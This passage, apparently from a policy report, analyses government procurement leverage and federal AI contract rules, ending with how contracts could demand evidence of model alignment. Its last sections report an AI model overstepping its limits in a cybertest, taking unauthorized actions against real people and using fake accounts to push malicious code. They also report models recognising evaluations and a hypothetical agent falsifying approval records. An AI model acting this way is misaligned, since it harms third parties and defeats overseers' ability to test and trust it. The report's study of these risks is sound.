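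It is unclear how many suppliers have left because of CMMC. The Pentagon says the programme is forcing innovative companies out, but Phase II never took effect. Some purchasing offices had, however, begun to apply its requirements early. Ramish and Prince write that small businesses' participation in defence work had been shrinking for 15 years, so CMMC can explain only part of the decline.

Defenders of CMMC accept that small companies need help but want to keep the outside assessments. Austin Berglas, a former FBI cyber official now at the security company BlueVoyant, argues in MeriTalk's *CMMC pause divides cyber experts on compliance future* that weakening the requirements is the wrong way to deal with high costs. CSIS proposes ten-year government loans, which companies could repay through their contract rates. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can cover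 CMMC costs. The Pentagon could also label less information as controlled, which would reduce the number of computers a company has to secure. These measures would keep the outside assessments but move some of their cost to the government, which benefits from them.

Davies told DefenseScoop in September that more than half of those who responded to the Pentagon supported the suspension. Assessors asked how the department would now prove that contractors were following the rules, and Davies conceded that it still had to work this out.

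In late October a Pentagon task force proposed several short- and medium-term steps, including clearer instructions for assessors, credit for work that companies have done under other security standards, and a narrower version of Phase II, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The department had not approved any of them by the end of the month. Most contractors surveyed by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

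## Whether federal buying power changes what everyone else is sold

The Pentagon feared that CMMC was driving small suppliers out of defence work. A supplier facing such a rule weighs what it would earn from the government against the cost of compliance. For the same reason, large vendors often build a separate version for the government and leave other customers with the existing product.

### The supplier's arithmetic

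Compliance pays if

*S* × *m* > *F* + *D*

Here *S* is the federal sales a supplier would gain by complying, and *m* is its profit margin on those sales before compliance costs. *F* is the fixed cost of compliance, including assessments, paperwork and changes to the product. *D* is the cost of delay, such as the profit the supplier loses when its engineers work on compliance instead of new features.

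The table applies this to two imaginary cloud companies over three years. All the figures are illustrative, though the small company's fixed cost is within the range of FedRAMP costs that providers gave GAO.

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | $60 million | $15 billion |
| Added federal sales (*S*) | $4.5 million | $300 million |
| Profit on those sales at a 50% margin | $2.25 million | $150 million |
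| Fixed cost (*F*) | $2 million | $10 million |
| Cost of delay (*D*) | $0.5 million | $20 million |
| Result | Loses $0.25 million | Gains $120 million |

The large company spends twelve times as much on compliance as the small one, but to break even it needs added federal sales equal to only 0.4% of its total sales, while the small company needs more than 8%.

The small company also takes a bigger risk. If it has an even chance of winning any federal customers, its expected profit falls to about $1.1 million, and it must spend the $2.5 million first. An established supplier already knows its federal customers, and it may gain further if the cost of compliance keeps new competitors out.

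The formula counts only sales that depend on compliance. If agencies would make 95% of their $300 million in purchases from the large company anyway, compliance adds just $15 million in sales and $7.5 million in profit, far less than the $30 million it costs. In 1990, the National Academies found that vendors had little incentive to build systems that could earn an Orange Book rating, because selling without one had not noticeably hurt them. Agencies therefore have the least leverage over the suppliers they would find hardest to replace, as FedRAMP discovered with Microsoft's GCC High.

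### One product or two

A vendor can comply by improving its standard product or by building a separate version for the government. A separate version requires duplicate servers, staff and testing, but the federal restrictions then don't apply to other customers.

Suppose a separate version would cost the large company an extra $45 million over three years. It could avoid that cost by changing its standard product, but the changes might slow new releases enough to lose 1% of its commercial sales. That would reduce its profit by about $74 million, so the separate version would be cheaper. If the requirement were something commercial customers liked or never noticed, such as a better audit log, a single product would be cheaper.

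For other buyers, whether a vendor changes its standard product or builds a separate federal version matters more than whether it complies. Every customer got C2 features when vendors added them to their standard operating systems. A cloud provider that builds a separate version for FedRAMP gives its other customers nothing directly, although its engineers may later reuse what they learned. The National Academies described a similar split in 1990, when agencies with classified data and their suppliers tended to demand rated systems while most of the market made do with weaker safeguards.

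Vendors can treat the government separately because it is a small part of the market. GAO has long put federal spending on information technology at more than $100 billion a year. Gartner, a market research company, forecast in October 2025 that worldwide spending would pass $6 trillion in 2026, which makes the federal share roughly 2%. If a vendor made that share of its sales to the government, a requirement that cut its profit from other customers by about 2% would cancel out its profit from federal sales.

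The government has much more influence over products that few others buy. In the 1980s the NSA wanted cheaper telephones for secret conversations and involved vendors in designing one, the STU-III. According to the National Academies, five companies competed on designs, and three went on to produce phones less than three years after the contract award. The price fell from over $10,000 a unit to about $2,000. A secure call needed a STU-III at both ends, so the Defense Department bought several thousand in 1990, most of them to lend to its contractors.

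### The Air Force's Windows desktops

Between 2004 and 2006 the Air Force used its buying power to change the settings on ordinary commercial software, working with Microsoft on a single secure configuration of Windows for its desktop and laptop computers. The organizations that helped develop it included the NSA, NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and the other armed services, according to Heitkamp (2007), an Air Force official who led the work. *AETC begins to implement the Air Force's Standard Desktop* (Orton, 2006) reports that the configuration was part of a five-year, $70 million services contract with Microsoft.

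A standard configuration makes updates faster because technicians can test a security patch once and install it everywhere. When configurations differ, a patch that works on one computer may break a program on another. Federal News Network (2015) reported that after the change, the Air Force cut its patching time from 57 days to 72 hours and saved $100 million a year in testing, but it did not explain the basis for the savings figure. By 2008, the configuration was on more than 500,000 Air Force computers, according to Heitkamp in *DOD's standards bearer* (Route Fifty, 2008).

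In March 2007 OMB told all agencies to adopt the Federal Desktop Core Configuration, a standard based on the Air Force's work, by 1 February 2008. Under contracts signed after 30 June 2007, other software companies had to supply programs that ran on the standard configuration, according to InformationWeek's *White House Sets Single Security Configuration For Windows Computers*. Programs for ordinary users had to work without administrator rights, which let a user, or malware the user has opened by mistake, change almost anything on the computer. Dell and Hewlett-Packard were soon delivering computers to the Air Force with the settings already in place, as Route Fifty's *FDCC model branches out* (2008) reports.

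The rule about administrator rights probably helped other buyers the most. A company that rewrote its program to run without them had little reason to keep selling the old version to everyone else. But nobody seems to have measured how many programs changed, and Microsoft was already pushing developers to make this change with Windows Vista.

Some evidence suggests that other organizations also copied the approach. According to Route Fifty's *Air Force sets standards for servers* (2008), a Microsoft manager said that standardizing servers, as the Air Force had later decided to do, was becoming the industry norm, and that Microsoft had helped develop server configurations for Miami-Dade County and large corporations. The manager ran Microsoft's work on the federal configuration and had an interest in presenting it as a success. The standard also needed upkeep, and by 2015 the council of federal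 chief information officers had decided to revive it, a decision Federal News Network welcomed.

### Green buildings in California

The best measurement of whether government purchasing changes what private buyers do comes from construction. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examines California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a private certification scheme. It tests whether private developers in those cities adopted LEED more often even though the rules did not apply to them.

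Cities that adopt such rules tend to be larger, richer and greener than others, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Simcoe and Toffel instead matched 26 cities that had a rule with 180 that did not. The matched cities had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses, a measure of environmental enthusiasm. Simcoe and Toffel compared how many private buildings developers registered for LEED in the two groups between 2001 and 2008.

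Each year that a city had a rule was associated with 2.1 additional private registrations. The average in the matched sample was 7.4 over the whole period, and Simcoe and Toffel describe the effect as a 30% increase. The number of architects, contractors and other professionals with LEED accreditation also rose by about 22%, but that estimate is less certain.

Cities might adopt a purchasing rule just as local developers are becoming interested in green building for other reasons, so Simcoe and Toffel also looked at neighbouring cities without a rule. Private registrations there rose by 12% relative to similar cities elsewhere. This is stronger evidence because the neighbours had not chosen the policy.

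The size of the effect is still uncertain. When Simcoe and Toffel tracked the same cities before and after adoption, they found a statistically significant increase in private registrations in neighbouring cities but not in the 26 cities that had adopted a rule, perhaps because there were so few. *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, an NBER digest of an earlier version of the study, reports a much larger effect, with LEED spreading nearly twice as fast in cities with a rule. The study also measures registrations rather than energy saved, much as NIAP's list records certificates rather than attacks prevented.

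Simcoe and Toffel think the rules worked by breaking a deadlock. Developers were reluctant to plan green buildings until local architects and contractors knew how to build them, and those professionals were reluctant to train until they saw demand. A city that committed to LEED for its own buildings gave the architects and contractors a reason to train. The data fit this explanation better than the idea that the rules only made people aware of LEED, since the effect was no larger in cities where voters cared more about the environment.

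CMMC faced a similar deadlock. Assessment firms had little reason to hire until they could count on customers, and the Pentagon then suspended the requirement that would have brought them those customers.

### Why these attempts worked

The Air Force and the Californian developers both got more than a certificate for their money. The Air Force saved on testing, and certified buildings rent for about 3% to 5% more, according to research that Simcoe and Toffel cite. By contrast, high-assurance Orange Book systems such as Digital's VAX kernel were usually slower, older or harder to use than their rivals.

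Compliance also cost little compared with the product. Microsoft only had to help choose settings for its existing operating system. The extra design and documentation for a typical LEED building cost about $30,000, though materials could add much more.

The Air Force could enforce its standard by using software to check computers' settings instead of inspecting paperwork. Heitkamp said the Air Force would check each Windows machine's configuration before letting it connect to the network. A computer that failed the check would be of little use without a connection, whereas an agency can waive a certificate requirement and still use the product.

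Governments were large customers in both cases. Federal, state and local governments account for 26% of spending on maintenance and repair construction, far more than the federal share of information technology spending. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results to markets where the government buys little, the standard is already mature, or buyers gain few direct benefits. At least the first of these conditions applies to most commercial software.

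### A condition of sale to anyone

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act takes a different approach, covering nearly all software and connected devices on the EU market, whoever buys them. Makers must design products securely, ship them with secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The law entered into force in December 2024. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026, and most other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

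A company that ignores a US procurement rule loses some federal sales, but one that ignores the EU's Cyber Resilience Act risks all its EU sales and fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also cannot limit the improvements to a government version. It could sell a less secure product outside Europe, but for most software, maintaining two versions would cost more than selling the more secure one everywhere.

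Under the Act, makers of most products will assess themselves, so the problem of evidence remains. Only certain categories, such as some firewalls and operating systems, face stricter procedures. Fixed costs are still hardest on small companies, which now have to pay them to sell to anyone in Europe. The law mostly does not cover cloud services that are not part of a product. No one will be able to tell for some years whether products have become more secure.

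### What AI developers earn from the government

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026), which relies on Reuters' review of the company's prospectus. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). At that share, government agencies would have paid the company less than $168 million in the quarter. If its margins are similar for all customers, a requirement that cost it just over 1% of its other sales would cancel out what it earns from governments.

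Some companies depend much more on federal customers. SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

Even the largest federal AI contracts are small for this industry. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning that much in little more than a day.

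Civilian agencies paid almost nothing at first. In August 2025 OpenAI offered them a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency through OneGov, GSA's programme for negotiating government-wide deals directly with technology companies. The government's previous contract price was $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Anthropic and Google soon made similar offers.

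| Developer | 2025 offer | Terms in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% discount, with payment by use, until the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% discount, with payment by use and no minimum purchase |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Extended again in November |

The sources for the newer terms are GSA, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026), and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements have no fixed value because agencies pay by use.

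The near-free offers could be a sign of federal leverage, since three of the leading developers were competing to supply their products for almost nothing. They presumably wanted future sales, a prestigious customer and officials used to their tools, and a government that can provide those things can ask for something in return.

An agency that pays $1 has almost no money to withhold. Future sales are also modest. At $191 a year each, licences for all of the roughly two million civilian federal employees would cost about $380 million, or around two days of Anthropic's revenue. Charging by use could bring in much more if agencies come to rely on AI agents that run for hours at a time.

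The low prices did not last either. In August 2026 the deals were about to expire, and GSA had announced no plan to renew them, FedScoop reported. Under its new agreement, OpenAI charges half the commercial price. After a year of nearly free use, some offices had probably come to depend on the tools, which would have weakened the government's position in negotiating new terms.

Also, only a rich company can afford to give a product away. GSA did not sign its first direct OneGov contract with a small business until October 2026, according to Konkel's *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (2026).

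The government tested its leverage over Anthropic in February 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The president ordered agencies to stop using the models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's executives said in court filings that the blacklisting could cut 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, according to Babu and Thomas of Reuters. That is far more than the company earned from government agencies, so the executives must have feared losing commercial customers too. Instead, annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion within months, Quartz reports, though it might have grown faster without the dispute. By October, GSA was expanding its agreement with Anthropic.

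A procurement rule for AI could still benefit other customers if it concerned the model itself. A developer can host a separate copy of a model for the government fairly cheaply, but training a separate frontier model is expensive. A developer that changed how it trained its main model to satisfy an agency would probably sell the result to everyone. But it could instead leave the main model unchanged and add training or instructions only to the government's copy.

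Federal regulation has already affected all of one developer's customers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone until the government lifted the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

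## Federal AI contract rules, 2024 to 2026

Federal contract requirements partly determine whether a developer changes its main model for the government. The first federal rules for buying AI focused on risks to the public. Later ones added restrictions on political bias and on vendors' use of government data. The rules include White House memoranda, an executive order and a GSA contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026.

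### Two memoranda in seven months

OMB issued its first memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, in September 2024. The memorandum directed agencies to get enough information from vendors to judge an AI system's risks, especially if the system could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies were to require vendors, by contract, to report serious incidents, generally within 72 hours. For generative AI, the memorandum also encouraged agencies to ask how the vendor had trained and tested the model, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Vendors could have included evidence about alignment in their answers, though the memorandum did not request it by name.

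M-24-18 covered solicitations issued from 23 March 2025, but OMB replaced it 11 days later, on 3 April, with M-25-22, which puts more emphasis on competition and control of data. Under M-25-22, a vendor may not train commercially available models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. Contracts should also make it practical to switch vendors, and agencies should favour American AI.

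A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires an agency to test an AI system and assess its effects before using it for "high-impact" purposes, such as decisions about benefits. The vendor has to supply whatever the agency needs for that assessment. Neither purchasing memorandum covers national security systems, where a misaligned model might do the most damage.

### Truthful and neutral

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which bars agencies from buying large language models (LLMs) that don't follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires it to be neutral and nonpartisan, and its developer must not intentionally build in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that violates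 these principles and does not fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for decommissioning the model.

OMB's memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025 as guidance on the order, gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, a vendor must provide its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report outputs that break the principles, and a model card or similar document describing the model. An agency that needs more can ask about the vendor's instructions to the model or the results of bias tests, but should avoid demanding the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour).

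The truthfulness principle overlaps with alignment, because a model that deliberately deceives its users violates it. The neutrality principle overlaps less, because it restricts judgments that developers put into a model on purpose, whereas misalignment usually means a model has picked up aims its developers did not intend. An agency may still receive some evidence about alignment incidentally, since leading developers often report alignment tests in the documents they publish with a new model.

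### Three versions of one clause

GSA turned these policies into a contract clause, 552.239-7001. It published the first draft on 6 March 2026 and planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main set of government-wide contracts. Industry objected strongly, and GSA issued a second draft on 17 June. The notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether the final clause would come through formal rulemaking or a class deviation, which is quicker.

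GSA chose to issue the clause as a class deviation, and at the end of September added it to memorandum RGO-2026-01, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026). Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, had issued the memorandum in January to carry out the president's order to cut back procurement rules, so GSA used a deregulatory document to add a new requirement. GSA could withdraw the clause as easily as OMB withdrew software attestation. Otherwise, the clause remains policy until GSA completes a formal rulemaking, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

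The table compares the parts of the three versions most relevant to a model's behaviour. The March column comes from the draft itself, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The June column relies mainly on *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), and the October column mainly on Will.

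| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts under which an LLM processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases of AI, including AI-enabled document and productivity tools |
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure both | A duty to ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, with most of the neutrality language gone |
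| Government testing | At any time, using the government's own benchmarks | The same, but the government must explain a finding of bias before acting on it | A right to run automated assessments, including for safety |
| Notice of changes that weaken guardrails | Within seven days of identifying the change | The same, or as soon as practicable for unplanned changes and security emergencies | Within seven days |
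| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance issues | The same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | No cap | A cap that the contracting officer sets for each contract | A cap of 25% of the affected order |

The October clause covers different uses of AI than the June draft did. Under the draft, a consulting firm that used a chatbot to write a report for an agency might have had to comply if government data passed through the chatbot. The October clause exempts the firm as long as the government does not receive or use the chatbot itself. The draft also exempted LLMs in common products such as word processors, but the October clause covers them if the LLM is "a material feature" and handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

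The exemption for internal tools makes sense for a rule about buying AI. But it means a contractor's AI agents could write much of the software it delivers to an agency without being subject to the clause, unless the contracting officer decided otherwise.

### A licence for "any lawful Government purpose"

The March draft's most disputed provision gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also barred the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". For example, an agency with legal authority to track a person could have asked the model to combine records about them, and the supplier could not have refused on the basis of a usage policy that prohibited tracking individuals.

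But under the same paragraph, the supplier did not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. Developers train some restrictions into the model and enforce others with separate filters, which they can switch off for one customer. The provision would therefore have applied more easily to filters than to refusals the model had learned. GSA did not explain what should happen when a supplier could not remove a refusal without retraining.

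The draft also required suppliers to tell the government when they weakened a model's guardrails. The two provisions are compatible if the government wanted to decide which guardrails applied, but a supplier could reasonably have been unsure which of its safety measures counted as discretionary.

GSA dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals in June. The revised licence covered only the purposes and work defined in the contract, and only the commercially available features needed for that work, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will mentions no return to the March wording when describing the October changes. The clause still overrides conflicting terms of service, as Wiley notes, so a supplier cannot use its standard agreement to avoid its other duties.

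### What industry asked for

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Many commenters argued that the draft put duties on companies that could not carry them out. A contractor often builds a product on a model that another company trained. Such a contractor can write instructions for the model and check its outputs, but has no access to the training data or the developer's internal tests.

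The June draft let such a contractor show diligence by passing the clause's requirements on to the developer or obtaining the developer's attestation. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) replied that neither would work, because large AI providers sell on standard terms and do not sign separate statements for each customer's contract. The Coalition, an association of government suppliers, suggested that GSA negotiate directly with the leading developers and publish a list of those it had accepted.

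The Coalition also objected to the requirement that a model "must be truthful". All LLMs sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, so even a careful contractor could break the rule. The Coalition asked instead for a duty to make commercially reasonable efforts. It called "neutral, nonpartisan" too subjective to test, and complained that bidders could not price the risk of decommissioning costs while the cap was left for the contracting officer to fill in. GSA adopted a version of the reasonable-efforts duty, cut most of the neutrality language and set a single cap.

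Palantir, which sells data analysis software and gives customers access to other companies' models, urged GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that GSA lacked authority to make it. The chipmaker Nvidia was more worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. As Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Nvidia warned that the draft would exclude these models from federal contracts because a publisher with no connection to the government could not meet the requirements.

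Nvidia proposed that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The October clause largely does this, since contractors must pass its requirements on only to subcontractors that handle government data. The principle suits a rule about protecting data, but it is a poor fit for alignment. If a contractor runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer never handles the government's data and so has no obligations under the clause, even though it is the company most likely to know how the model acquired its behaviour. The contractor must make "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, but the developer might not count as one.

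### The October clause and a model's behaviour

Several provisions of the October clause could help an agency that is worried about alignment.

The first, on accuracy, requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the LLM to answer factual questions, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Because this duty applies to the contractor's efforts, a contractor can meet it even if the model sometimes misleads people. It also concerns answers to questions, while the risk from a misaligned model grows when the model acts on its own. An AI agent could describe every regulation correctly and still delete files without permission.

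"Reasonable efforts" also resembles the limiting phrases in CISA's attestation form, and a breach would be similarly hard to prove. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the new wording a better balance because it gives officials less room to impose a political agenda, but he warned in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that an administration could still read it broadly.

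The right to test may be the most useful provision. The government can run automated assessments of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. An agency could use this right to check whether an agent stops when instructed, or reports when a task has failed. The March draft also required suppliers to provide the tools to run these tests on the system officials actually use, which matters because a supplier's settings can change how a model behaves. It let the government keep its test questions secret so that a developer could not train the model to pass them.

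The clause does not require anyone to use this right to test, and it sets no safety standard that models must meet. The provision's value depends on whether agencies have people who can design good tests and interpret the results. CISA never began its more specific plan to check a sample of software attestations. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another civil liberties group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared that officials could use the phrase to reject a supplier whose output they disliked.

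Contractors must also notify the agency within seven days after a material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes outputs less truthful or more biased, or degrades performance. An agency may therefore use the weaker model for up to a week before hearing about it. The duty is fairly clear when a developer deliberately makes such a change, for example by letting its agent run commands without asking for approval. If a routine update unintentionally makes the agent more likely to hide its mistakes, the contractor can report this only once someone has noticed. A model that was already misaligned when the agency bought it would not trigger the notice requirement, because it has not changed.

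The government's right to suspend use "at any time" is broader than it was in June, when a suspension was to last until the contractor had fixed the performance issues. An official can now act on a suspicion without proving that the model has failed. This helps if an agent starts behaving dangerously, but an office that relies on the model for daily work may hesitate to suspend it, much as FedRAMP hesitated to reject Microsoft's GCC High after agencies had adopted it.

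The cap on decommissioning costs limits a contractor's liability to 25% of the order's value. If an agency terminates a $2 million order for cause and spends $800,000 replacing the model, it can recover at most $500,000 of that from the contractor. Under the $1 offers that developers made to agencies in 2025, the cap would have been 25 cents. Liability for 25% of a large order could still matter to a contractor, and without a cap some small firms might not bid. But the capped liability gives a developer little reason to spend money on alignment research. The loss of future federal business is probably a stronger incentive, though even that is small for the largest developers.

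The clause also has a documentation requirement, under which a contractor must still explain on request how it tests for violations of the unbiased AI principles, although the clause no longer lists them. The June draft also covered any other information the government needed to evaluate the model's "performance, risks, and effectiveness". An agency could have used that wording to request records of alignment tests the developer had already done, but not to order new tests, because the draft covered only existing documents. The draft also exempted trade secrets and model weights.

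### The Pentagon and Anthropic

GSA released its March draft soon after the government's public break with Anthropic (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, and it designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic insisted on limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

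Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. It also argued that AI enables a new kind of surveillance by assembling scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of someone's life, and that the law does not yet adequately address this. On this view, the developer knows the limits of its product and should be free to decline uses it considers unsafe, as other suppliers can.

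The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Commanders cannot easily plan to use a tool whose supplier might object to the mission. Congress and the courts already set limits on the armed forces, and they answer to the public in a way that a company does not.

These arguments support ending a contract more clearly than they support the designation. The department could have bought from a developer that accepted its terms. Congress wrote the laws on supply-chain risk mainly to deal with adversaries who might sabotage government systems, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

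In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In mid-November the ruling still stood, and GSA was still selling Claude to civilian agencies.

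The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, because every developer influences its models through training and most can update them remotely. If that control is a risk, the government has grounds to ask all developers for evidence that they have not given a model hidden loyalties and cannot interfere with it during an operation.

The dispute also shows that alignment is hard to write into a contract when the developer and the user want different things, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did. The Pentagon would have seen a model's refusal to help with mass surveillance as a failure, even though the model was working as Anthropic intended. A contract that required an "aligned" model would need to specify whose instructions take priority when they conflict, and which refusals the buyer agrees in advance to accept.

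### Testing outside the contract

The White House has dealt with the most capable models mainly outside procurement. A June 2026 executive order provided for voluntary testing of frontier models before release. In August, officials said the government would review closed models, but not open ones, for security risks, though this could change as the technology advances, according to a New York Times report that Will cites. On 29 September, the day after GSA added its clause to the memorandum, the president issued another order and AI companies agreed to an accord.

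Testing before release has an advantage over a purchasing rule because it examines a model before anyone depends on it. But a developer can decline a voluntary test, and an agency has no contractual remedy for a broken promise in an accord unless it also writes that promise into a contract.

In the defence authorization act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for its AI suppliers, covering dangers such as theft and tampering. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) has no general clause on AI. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 these experts were urging the council to set standards for how agencies use AI to evaluate bids.

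As of early December 2026, no published government-wide rule appears to require a supplier to provide evidence that its model is aligned. GSA's clause comes closest. It lets the government test for safety and requires suppliers to report weakened guardrails, but a supplier can win a contract under it without submitting any alignment test results. Individual agencies can ask for more, and some may already do so, particularly in classified contracts, whose terms are not public.

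## What a contract could demand as proof of alignment

A contract stricter than GSA's clause might require that a model not covertly act against the instructions of its operator, which here is the federal agency deploying it.

Suppose the agency uses an AI agent to process benefit claims and tells it never to reject one without an official's approval. The agent would violate the requirement if it rejected 40 claims and recorded that an official had approved the rejections. Openly declining to process a claim would not be a violation, so the requirement avoids disputes over refusals like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It would be difficult to decide whether a false record was a deception or a mistake, so a contract could instead count any forbidden action that the agent hides or misreports as a violation, though this would include some honest mistakes.

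The table gives five hypothetical drafts of the requirement, adapted from the security schemes. No agency appears to have proposed any of them.

| Draft and its model | What the contract requires | What satisfies it | What shows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluation (Orange Book) | The model passes the government's own tests before an agency uses it | A report by government evaluators who found no covert violations | A covert violation in a later test or in use |
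| Private laboratory (Common Criteria) | An accredited laboratory tests the model against a published profile | A certificate for the version and settings the agency uses | A covert violation in a situation the profile covers, or a switch to an uncertified version |
| Authorization and monitoring (FedRAMP) | An official accepts the risk, and the supplier monitors the model afterwards | A first assessment, then complete logs and regular reports | A violation the supplier failed to report, or missing logs |
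| Attestation (the Common Form) | An executive signs that the company knows of no covert violations except those it lists | The signed statement, with records to support it | A record showing that the company knew of another |
| Disclosure (the SBOM) | The supplier hands over its alignment test results, methods and incident reports | A complete set in an agreed format | A missing or altered result |

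### What alignment tests can show

All five drafts depend on alignment tests, which typically put a model in a simulated job and give it chances to misbehave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked as research assistants at a fictional AI company, while another AI model simulated the users and the tool results. The assistants had to help change or monitor an AI model's behaviour, in some scenarios their own, and could have sabotaged the work by doing it badly.

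The evaluators found no sabotage by any of the four models, although two often openly refused tasks. They cautioned that a model inclined to sabotage might do so only when it was highly confident it wouldn't be caught. They tested only a limited set of scenarios.

However, tests can reveal bad behaviour, sometimes by accident. In an AISI test of hacking skills, evaluators asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

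AISI then re-created the incident in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

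Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after such incidents in cybersecurity tests. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards.

### When a model recognizes the test

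In December 2026 AISI reported that models were becoming harder to monitor. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). In the earlier case study, a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 17.1% of cases when it could reason first. The tests may have differed, so the difference between the models may not explain the whole increase.

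Models are also fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test and real transcripts and scored each model on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers outscored that developer's older ones.

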